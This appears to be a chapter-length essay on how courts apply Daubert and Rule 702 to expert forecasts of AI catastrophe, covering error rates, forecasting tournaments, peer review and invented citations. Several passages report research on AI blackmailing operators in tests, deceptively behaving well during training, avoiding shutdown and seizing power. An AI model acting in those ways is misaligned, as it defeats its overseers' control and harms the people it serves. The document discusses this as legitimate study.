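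Some sceptical claims are easier to test, and a few have already failed a test. The blackmail experiment refuted the idea that a model will never act against its operator unless someone trains or tells it to. The statement in Field's survey that people can always turn off badly behaved AI systems is too broad for any experiment to establish. An engineer could instead claim that a particular model, with particular permissions, will stop when told to in at least 999 of 1,000 trials. Anyone with access to the model could test this claim, though the result would not cover the model's successors.

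Under Rule 702, a company's expert who testifies that a system will remain controllable has to meet the same requirements as a critic who testifies that it won't. But excluding both experts would do more harm to the party with the burden of proof, usually the plaintiff, because that party needs the evidence to prove its case. The company could then win without anyone having tested its expert's claim.

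## Asking for an error rate when the event happens once or never

Another Daubert factor is a technique's known or potential error rate. A laboratory can measure this rate for a DNA test by running it on thousands of samples for which it already knows the correct result. Nobody can do that for a forecast of human extinction, so a witness who offers one needs some other way to show that it is reliable.

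### What a measured error rate looks like

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) concerned a pistol that police found in a chest that belonged to Gissantaner's roommate. Gissantaner had a felony conviction, so he could not legally possess a gun. An analyst concluded that the skin cells on the pistol came from three people and entered the results into STRmix, a program that estimates how much of a mixture each person contributed. Gissantaner matched the smallest contributor, who had left only 8 or 9 cells. STRmix calculated that the DNA results were 49 million times more likely if he had contributed to the mixture than if he hadn't.

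The ratio of 49 million to 1 is neither an error rate nor the probability that Gissantaner held the gun, since his cells could have reached it through a handshake with his roommate. To find out how often STRmix is wrong, scientists make mixtures from known people's DNA and check the program's answers. The program can link someone to a mixture they did not contribute to (a false positive) or miss someone who did (a false negative). In one peer-reviewed study of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture, it correctly excluded 99.1 per cent. Most of the false positives had low ratios, so a mistake at 49 million to 1 should be much rarer than the overall rate suggests.

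A single figure for accuracy can hide one of these errors. Suppose a company says its test for dangerous AI capabilities is right 99 per cent of the time. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, a test that passed every model would be just as accurate while missing every dangerous one.

A method's error rate may also differ from its user's. Duke Law (2020) explained during the appeal that the trial judge had excluded the STRmix evidence mainly because the Michigan State Police laboratory had not properly validated the program for samples this complex. The laboratory had not supplied false-positive rates from its own tests on similar mixtures. The Sixth Circuit reversed the decision, finding that the laboratory had successfully tested even smaller traces of DNA, and said the defence could raise any missing figures in cross-examination. The Third Circuit later agreed with nearly all of this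 reasoning when it approved TrueAllele, the program from *Wakefield*.

Courts don't always insist on an error rate. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit upheld testimony from a DNA analyst who said his process had no known error rate and no accepted way to determine one, according to Lexis Legal News (2016). The lack of an error rate therefore wouldn't automatically exclude a forecast about AI.

### Predicting violence in *Barefoot v. Estelle*

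The hardest precedent on prediction is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), in which the error rate was known and very high. In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. For him to be sentenced to death, the jury also had to find a probability that he would commit further violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society.

Prosecutors called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, neither of whom had examined Barefoot. They answered a long hypothetical question that described him and his four earlier convictions, all for non-violent offences. Holbrook said there was a probability that Barefoot would be violent. Grigson put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute", whether or not Barefoot was in prison. The jury deliberated for an hour, and Barefoot was sentenced to death.

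The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that about two in three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence were wrong. This figure covers only people whom psychiatrists had called dangerous, so it doesn't show how many of those they called safe later attacked someone. Predictions with this error rate could still be much better than chance. If one offender in ten became violent, warnings given at random would come true one time in ten, while the psychiatrists' warnings came true one time in three. But the association added that a layman with the relevant statistics could do at least as well, so psychiatric training contributed nothing.

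Justice White, writing for the majority, noted that Texas already asked jurors to predict dangerousness. If they could do so without psychiatrists, he saw no reason to stop them from hearing psychiatrists' views. He added that courts relied on similar predictions elsewhere, such as when deciding whether to confine someone who was mentally ill, and that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". He also trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose bad forecasts, but this safeguard was weak in Barefoot's case because the defence had called no expert at trial.

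Justice Blackmun, who would write *Daubert* ten years later, dissented. He might have tolerated such testimony in a suit for money, but not when a life was at stake. He feared jurors would give a medical specialist's words more weight than the science justified.

*Barefoot* is only of limited help to a lawyer who wants a federal judge to admit a forecast about AI. White stressed that the question was whether the Constitution prohibited the testimony, not whether the federal rules of evidence allowed it. Under those rules, judges must now check that expert testimony is reliable before admitting it.

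*Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (2024) calls the decision the most roundly criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history. The Texas Defender Service's *Deadly Speculation* examined the records of 155 prisoners whom prosecution experts had called dangerous, and found that only about 5 per cent later committed a serious assault. The organisation represents people facing execution, and prison itself prevents some violence. But Holbrook and Grigson had both said their predictions about Barefoot applied inside prison too. Texas executed Barefoot in 1984, so nobody could find out whether they were right about him.

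### How to score a forecast

Grigson's certainty was a failure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated but not very useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, she could give that same forecast every morning, but it wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

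The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a forecaster's score is the average squared difference between her forecast probabilities and the outcomes. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If psychiatrists' warnings come true one time in three, a psychiatrist who gives each warning a probability of 100 per cent scores 0.67, while one who gives each 33 per cent scores 0.22.

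These scores become much less informative when events are rare. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5 per cent chance and another gives it 0.1 per cent, and you initially think each is equally likely to be right. The event does not happen. The first forecaster gave this outcome a 95 per cent chance and the second gave it 99.9 per cent. Dividing 99.9 by 95 gives about 1.05, so the odds are only 1.05 to 1 in favour of the second forecaster.

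Each further non-event multiplies the odds by 1.05 again if the events are independent and the forecasters give the same probabilities, so it takes about 60 to reach 20 to 1. Sixty years without an AI catastrophe might not count as 60 independent tests, because the same reason could explain them all, such as no system yet being capable of causing one.

A single occurrence would be much more informative, shifting the odds by a factor of 50 towards the forecaster who said 5 per cent. But if the event is human extinction, nobody would survive to score the forecasts.

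### What a forecasting tournament found

Since no one can score extinction forecasts directly, researchers have looked for substitutes, such as a person's record on related questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to compare forecasting skill with specialist knowledge in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on mostly short-range questions about politics and economics. Participants wrote out their reasoning and tried to persuade one another.

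The median forecasts in this table come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. "Catastrophe" means AI causes the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
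| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Surviving until 2031 will be almost no evidence of which group is right, because the two groups' forecasts for 2030 imply that it would shift the odds by only about 1.0002 to 1.

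The experts may not have been typical of their field. About 42 per cent of all the experts in the tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider extinction risks a priority.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views during months of discussion. People who were especially worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs, particularly on questions about a future so distant that the results were unlikely to embarrass them.

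### What the near-term questions have shown so far

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Across three standard tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

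These surprises are much stronger evidence than a few non-events. Multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent, but the same rapid progress in language models improved all four. A fair figure would be much lower, and it would apply only to forecasts of AI progress, since someone who is right about how quickly AI will learn mathematics can still be wrong about whether people will lose control of it.

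The wider results give a court no reason to prefer either group. Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple forecast of no change. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Participants with better short-range scores did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-range risk.

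The institute also tried to find near-term questions that would help settle the long-term one. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 22 participants looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. The concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow this gap by only about one percentage point.

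### Current expert panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project that now collects checkable forecasts about AI. Its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy answer new questions every month. Their median forecast was that by 2030 AI would use 7 per cent of American electricity and assist with 18 per cent of American work hours.

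In a later round, forecasters estimated when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2030. The median superforecaster expected it in 2028, so superforecasters are no longer always the more cautious group about AI progress. Participants also forecast the length of task AI could complete at that success rate by the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, compared with the 1.5 hours AI could manage when they answered.

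A witness with a good record on many questions like these could give a judge something close to an error rate for a capability claim. The record would have to be the witness's own, unless the witness used the panel's combined forecast. Combining forecasts seems to help, since the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's.

The panel's ninth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also covered the probability of AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity, along with smaller AI disasters and losses from cybercrime. The cybercrime forecasts will be checkable relatively soon, but a good record on financial losses would be only limited evidence that the panel can predict the deaths of hundreds of millions of people.

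### Comparing AI with past events

Forecasters can also start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases used to estimate how often an event happens. Car insurers do this when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of people of a similar age in the same city. Choosing the class always involves judgement. A country leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency, and each class might give a different probability.

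The choice of comparison group matters even more for estimates of human extinction from AI. Someone who compares AI with earlier inventions will find no human extinctions, while someone who compares people with species that met a more capable competitor will find many extinctions. Either group could give a witness a respectable-looking number, so a judge would need to ask why the chosen group was the right one and how much the number would change with another.

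### Using agreement in place of an outcome

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring to reward effort on questions that would not resolve for decades. Participants earned more if they accurately predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say. The idea is that if everyone is trying to work out the truth, thinking carefully about the question is the best way to predict the others' answers.

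Participants who did well on this measure tended to give lower risks. The median risk of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may know one another's views from earlier discussions. Their agreement could therefore reflect shared habits just as easily as shared knowledge.

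Predictions about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of a question that asked panellists what other panellists would later conclude. Readers could have mistaken the answers for probabilities of the events themselves.

### The argument that extinction probabilities are unreliable

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these substitutes works well enough for governments to use. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. AI extinction has no suitable past cases and no theory from which to calculate the risk.

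They contrast extinction from AI with a large asteroid impact, which nobody has recorded either. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should occur. They can also use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global disaster. Researchers have no comparable way to use small AI accidents to estimate the probability of extinction.

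Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record would help. They imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability, but one never reports one below 1 per cent. That forecaster could greatly exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger, yet it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95 per cent sure that the other had the better Brier score. With a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million.

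Those figures assume that the two forecasters predict different events, few of which are rare. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, and about a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1 per cent. People can therefore detect exaggeration in fields with many comparable rare events, such as failures of aircraft parts. Extinction caused by AI has no such set of comparable events, so the practical objection still holds, although the figure of a trillion overstates it.

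They also suspect that many estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high estimate may show commitment to the cause. They acknowledge some reasons estimates might be too low, but set those reasons aside because they think people who want to restrict AI should have to justify doing so.

Later evidence has weakened one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They wrote that anyone who puts some trust in extinction estimates should prefer the forecasting specialists' figures to the AI experts', because domain experts had done worse in earlier research. On the tournament's AI questions, the experts have since done better than the specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather forecast nearer milestones, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel.

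### Replies in defence of the numbers

Molly Hickman replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people will make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and, before that, the Forecasting Research Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves refer to policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", a word that readers may interpret very differently. A number makes the disagreement clear and shows how much new evidence changes someone's mind.

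Hickman also thinks forecasters can be useful without a good reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They had raised it to 70 per cent by 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is one success, chosen afterwards, and forecasters had many past invasions to learn from. But it does show that a group can respond sensibly to new evidence about an event that experts disagree on.

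Her strongest point for a court is that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress should lose some credibility when they dismiss its dangers. The tournament's results support using such a record to judge claims about progress, but so far they show no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about extinction. A clearly stated probability also doesn't show how the witness reached it.

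Hickman also questions Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. She asks by how much, and they have no error rate for that prediction either.

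## What peer review and publication show

A forecast that nobody can score can still go through peer review, in which other specialists read research before a journal or conference accepts it. A judge can easily find out whether research has been peer reviewed, but it is harder to know how much that should raise the court's confidence that the research is right.

### What the Supreme Court said about publication

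The plaintiffs in *Daubert* offered a reanalysis of published studies that had found no link between Bendectin and birth defects. The trial judge excluded the reanalysis because it had not been peer reviewed or published in a journal, so one question for the Supreme Court was whether scientific testimony needs peer review.

Blackmun wrote that a judge should treat publication, or the lack of it, as relevant but not decisive. He valued peer review because scrutiny by other scientists makes it more likely that someone will notice a flaw in the method. But he added that publication does not always correlate with reliability, and that some claims are "too particular, too new, or of too limited interest" for a journal.

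Claims about AI can easily fall under these exceptions. Whether a chatbot's advice injured one customer is probably too particular for a journal, and tests of a model released last month are too new.

### Research done independently of the lawsuit

When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, Judge Alex Kozinski also considered whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit or had formed their opinions in order to testify. He gave three reasons for trusting independent research. Scientists who recorded their findings before anyone hired them are less able to adjust those findings to suit a client. Their work normally has to satisfy funders and institutions. And few scientists are usually studying the exact question in a case, so lawyers can't easily find one who will give the answer they want.

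The plaintiffs' experts had done no such research on Bendectin. Kozinski treated peer review as the other main way to show that their methods were sound, but they had published only on other subjects, though one had written 125 papers. Kozinski thought peer review might have caught the arithmetic errors in testimony from other Bendectin cases.

Despite these failings, Kozinski was inclined to give most of the experts another chance to defend their methods. The plaintiffs still lost because none of those experts claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects, which the court considered necessary to prove that the drug had probably caused the plaintiffs' defects.

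The Ninth Circuit has since warned judges not to rely too heavily on either test. In *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline*, a 2017 decision cited in the National Academies chapter, it held that a trial judge had given too much weight to the absence of publication and independent research. The case involved a rare disease, and researchers publish few studies of such diseases.

Most research on AI risk would pass the independence test. Russell, for example, had published on AI safety long before he testified for Musk. But Kozinski's third reason is weak in a divided field. A lawyer can hire Yampolskiy to give a high probability of catastrophe or LeCun to give a low one, without asking either to change his mind. The test also covers only the influence of a lawsuit. A company that tests its own model before releasing it has a financial interest in the result even if no lawsuit is involved.

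### What reviewers check

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences such as NeurIPS. In 2021 nearly every paper there had at least three reviewers, all unpaid. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the review form, on which reviewers assessed originality, quality, clarity and significance. They were not asked to rerun the experiments. One option on the form let reviewers say they were "fairly confident" in their assessment but had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

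NeurIPS has also measured how consistent its decisions are. In 2014 its organisers, Cortes and Lawrence, had two separate committees judge about a tenth of the submissions. They revisit the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with more papers, without telling the committees.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
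| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected share if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Many of these disagreements were over borderline papers. When the 2021 organisers asked senior reviewers about the split decisions, 48 per cent of their answers were that the paper could have gone either way. Other cases should worry a court more, because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed.

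Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, came from individual opinion. When they counted citations seven years later, higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, not accuracy, but if this conclusion is right, peer review is of some use to a judge, who only has to decide whether work meets a minimum standard.

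### Where arguments about AI risk appear

Leading journals and conferences have published some warnings about AI. In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. At NeurIPS in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved mathematically that, in certain environments, the best strategy for most goals involves keeping options open, for example by avoiding being switched off.

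Many influential arguments about AI first appeared outside peer-reviewed journals. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that an AI system might develop a goal of its own and behave well during training so that nobody would change that goal. They posted the paper on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers that journals have not necessarily reviewed. The same year, Paul Christiano wrote a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, describing how people might gradually lose control of AI. Nick Bostrom and Russell made their arguments in books, *Superintelligence* (2014) and *Human Compatible* (2019). In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith wrote a long report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, on whether AI systems might seize power.

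AI companies also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 included a blackmail test like the one in *Agentic Misalignment*. A company can publish a system card without a journal's approval.

The same finding may appear in several of these places. The insecure-code experiment, for example, was a preprint for most of a year before *Nature* published it. If a lawyer calls research "only a preprint", that description may be out of date.

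### The strain from AI-written papers and reviews

In October 2025 arXiv tightened its rules for computer science. Its announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025), says that review articles, which summarise other research, and position papers, which argue for a view, must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will accept them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write".

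The change matters for claims about catastrophe because many of them appear in position papers. A new position paper in arXiv's computer science category should now have passed peer review, but an older one may not have. The requirement does not apply to reports of new experiments.

In 2026 arXiv began suspending authors for a year if there is incontrovertible evidence that they submitted unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that tools for catching such papers are useful only briefly because AI systems and their users adapt. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

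Reviewers use AI too. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another major machine-learning conference. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose their use of AI and holds them responsible for its output. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of its submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken rules on AI that they had agreed to follow.

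A court that relies on peer review is relying on specialists' judgement. A review doesn't provide that judgement if the reviewer pasted in an AI system's answer without reading the paper. A review that involved AI can still be useful, though, because an AI system may find mistakes that a tired volunteer would miss.

### Whether a lack of review is a bad sign

A judge might conclude that arguments about AI catastrophe would be in journals if they were any good. Kozinski reasoned this way about Bendectin. The litigation had lasted more than a decade, and journal editors would have been keen to publish sound evidence against such a widely used drug. Yet apart from the manufacturer's experts, no scientist had thought the plaintiffs' studies worthy of "verification, refutation or even comment".

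Researchers can fairly reply that AI risk is a young field and that its critics do comment, often within days. Peer review is slower. NeurIPS took four months to reach its decisions in 2021, and a company may replace a model soon after researchers test it.

Public criticism can also reveal problems that reviewers did not prevent. Turner later wrote online that he sometimes imagined retracting his NeurIPS paper because it might mislead people into treating a proof about ideal strategies as a forecast of how trained AI systems would behave. A judge who checked only that the paper had passed peer review would miss this warning.

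But nobody has to respond to a forum post, and the people who respond may share its author's assumptions. Most of the researchers in Field's survey had at best heard of instrumental convergence, so their silence about arguments based on it doesn't mean they looked for mistakes and found none.

Kozinski's reasoning suggests that courts should ask why the work is unpublished and whether capable critics have examined it anyway. A lack of review should count little against tests finished last month, but more against an argument that its author has repeated for ten years without submitting it anywhere or answering the main objections.

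### What could serve the same purpose

Replication is better evidence for an experimental finding than peer review, because somebody repeats the experiment, as another team did with the insecure-code result. Outsiders can do this only if they have the data, the code and a suitable model. When a company reports a test of a model that nobody else can use, a court is in much the same position as the New York judges who had to assess DNA software that outside scientists could not examine.

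Critics can examine each step of an argument like Carlsmith's, even though it contains no experiment to repeat. Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review his report, then published their comments. He had estimated the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent. The reviewers' estimates ranged from far below 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent. An opposing lawyer could use the reviews to find the steps that informed critics reject, though the reviews did not establish the right number. Conferences often keep reviews of rejected papers private, so a court may never see the objections to those papers.

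Adversarial review works best when the reviewers want to find mistakes and were not chosen by the author. Such people can publish rebuttals, as Hickman did in response to Narayanan and Kapoor. Rebuttals are most useful if the original author replies, because a judge can then see which objections remain unanswered.

### Checking the sources in *Kohls v. Ellison*

An expert's sources also need checking, as a lawsuit over Minnesota's ban on certain election deepfakes showed. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with a declaration on AI, deepfakes and their dangers to democracy. It was written by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies communication and technology. After the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that the declaration contained fabricated material, Hancock admitted that it cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He had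 used GPT-4o to help write it and had not noticed the errors.

In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison*. She did not dispute his qualifications and believed the errors were accidental, but wrote that his use of false citations "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was particularly troubled that he normally checked citations with software when writing academic articles but had not done so for a document he signed under penalty of perjury. He had not shown the rigour of his ordinary work, which the Supreme Court's decision in *Kumho* requires of expert testimony.

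Provinzino did not carry out a full *Daubert* analysis because she was deciding whether to suspend the law while the case continued, and courts relax the rules of evidence at that stage. In August 2026 a federal court in Tacoma went further in *LeDoux v. Outliers*, finding that invented citations made an expert's opinions unreliable under Rule 702 itself. The judge dismissed the case because the plaintiff did not have enough evidence without that expert, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026).

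Peer reviewers often miss invented citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 that the detection company GPTZero had found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. One of these citations named its author as "Firstname Lastname". *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025.

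Journals do not reliably correct such errors either. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 2,241 biology preprints containing references they could not match to any known work. They estimated that 85.3 per cent of the invented references survived into the published versions. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in about one biomedical paper in 2,828 in 2023, rising to one in 277 in early 2026.

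In a lawsuit, the other side has a strong reason to look up every source, and doing so takes no scientific training. An invented citation suggests that the expert never read the evidence supposedly behind the opinion. The opinion could still be right, and Hancock stood by every point he had made. Even a genuine article may not support what the expert claims, so someone has to read it to check.

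## Checking that the conclusion follows from the data

An expert's opinion may claim more than its sources support, even when those sources are genuine and sound. Clause (d) of Rule 702 addresses this problem and draws on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997).

### The evidence that PCBs promoted Robert Joiner's cancer

Robert Joiner became an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, in 1973. He often had to reach into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers, and it sometimes splashed into his eyes and mouth. In 1983 the city discovered PCBs in some of the fluid. Doctors diagnosed Joiner with small-cell lung cancer in 1991. He had smoked for about eight years, both his parents had smoked, and his family had a history of lung cancer. He therefore claimed only that PCBs had "promoted" his cancer, and that without them it would have developed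 many years later, if at all.

Joiner's experts relied partly on experiments in which researchers injected massive doses of PCBs into the stomachs or abdomens of infant mice, which then developed cancer. Joiner was an adult, the transformer fluid generally contained no more than 500 parts per million of PCBs, and he had a different type of cancer. No study had shown that PCBs caused cancer in adult mice, and one of his experts admitted that none had shown it in any other species. Instead of trying to explain why the results still applied to him, Joiner's lawyers argued as if the question were whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion.

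The experts also cited four studies of people.

| People studied | Lung cancer deaths | Why the Court thought the study did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at an Italian plant that used PCBs | Higher than expected | The researchers saw no grounds for blaming exposure at the plant |
| Workers at Monsanto's PCB plant in Illinois | Somewhat higher than expected | The increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers suggested no link |
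| Norwegian cable workers exposed to mineral oil | Significantly higher | The researchers did not mention PCBs |
| People in Japan exposed to PCBs | Significantly higher | They had also swallowed toxic rice oil, among other possible causes of cancer |

The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony, an appeals court reversed her, and the Supreme Court upheld her ruling. Joiner had quoted *Daubert*'s instruction to examine an expert's methods and not the conclusions. Chief Justice Rehnquist replied that the two "are not entirely distinct from one another". Experts often extrapolate from data, but a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's say-so. A judge may decide that there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

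The Court held that the judge had not abused her discretion by excluding the testimony. It did not hold that PCBs were harmless or that she had to exclude the testimony, so another judge might lawfully have admitted the same evidence.

### Weighing the studies together

Justice Stevens agreed that each study was unpersuasive by itself, but pointed out that Joiner's experts had never claimed otherwise. They had considered all the research together, along with his medical records and their interviews with him. The Environmental Protection Agency and the defendants' own experts assessed risks the same way. Stevens thought an expert could reasonably combine the Italian and Monsanto results with other data and infer that PCBs promote lung cancer. He also doubted that the justices had seen enough to judge, because the experts had relied on work by at least thirteen researchers and the record contained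 only one of the studies. He would have sent the question back to the appeals court.

Simple arithmetic supports his concern. Suppose five independent findings are each twice as likely if a chemical causes a disease as if it doesn't. Any one of them leaves considerable doubt, but together they multiply the odds by 32. A judge who rejected them one at a time would discard strong evidence. This calculation only works if the findings are independent. If the exposed workers in all five studies also smoked more than other people, the five findings together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

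A federal appeals court in Boston, the First Circuit, adopted reasoning like Stevens's in 2011. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, had worked with products containing benzene for about thirty years when he developed acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL), an extremely rare disease. His expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, gave five reasons for thinking that benzene can cause it:

- Scientists almost all accept that benzene causes acute myeloid leukaemia, the group of diseases that includes APL.
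- All the diseases in that group probably begin in the same kind of damaged stem cell.
- Benzene's breakdown products damage chromosomes in the bone marrow, where those cells are.
- Two of these products block an enzyme that maintains chromosomes, and some cancer drugs that block the same enzyme cause APL.
- In the few studies that counted APL separately, workers exposed to benzene had it more often than expected.

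The First Circuit later corrected its opinion in an *Errata Sheet*, acknowledging that the increase in the last of these was not statistically significant. Smith estimated that a conclusive study would need hundreds of thousands of heavily exposed workers.

In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group, Inc.*, the trial judge held a four-day hearing, found that no line of evidence was strong enough, and excluded Smith's opinion. Chief Judge Lynch (2011) wrote that the trial judge had wrongly treated the evidence "atomistically". Smith had claimed only that the lines of evidence supported his conclusion when combined.

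This kind of reasoning is called inference to the best explanation. As described by Carl Cranor, a philosopher who testified for Milward, a scientist notices that a disease seems to be associated with an exposure, ranks the possible explanations by plausibility, looks for evidence that would distinguish between them, and then weighs all the available evidence. There is no formula for the final step, but Lynch observed that doctors use similar judgement when they diagnose patients.

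That freedom also makes the method easy to abuse, because a witness can always say that weak evidence adds up. The National Academies chapter cites a 2017 case about the antidepressant Zoloft. The Third Circuit accepted the method in general but upheld the exclusion of an expert who had not applied it reliably. The court repeated a rule that any unreliable step in the analysis makes the testimony inadmissible. Judges who can't assess the steps may appoint an independent expert to help, as Justice Breyer urged in *Joiner*.

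### The appeals courts since the 2023 amendment

The amendment weakened the part of *Milward* where Lynch wrote that weak factual support for an opinion generally affects its weight, not its admissibility. She cited *Smith v. Ford Motor*, which the National Academies chapter now lists among the decisions that misstated the law on this point. Her argument for considering the evidence as a whole doesn't depend on that part, and the chapter still treats that argument as sound.

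The Ninth Circuit addressed the amendment in a case about the weedkiller Roundup. Peter Engilis had sprayed it at his homes in Florida for 25 years, and in 2014 doctors diagnosed him with a form of leukaemia. His expert, the oncologist Andrew Schneider, used an accepted technique in which a doctor lists the possible causes of a patient's illness and rules out those the evidence does not support. Schneider ruled out obesity as a cause because a fact sheet of unclear origin recorded Engilis as "negative" for it.

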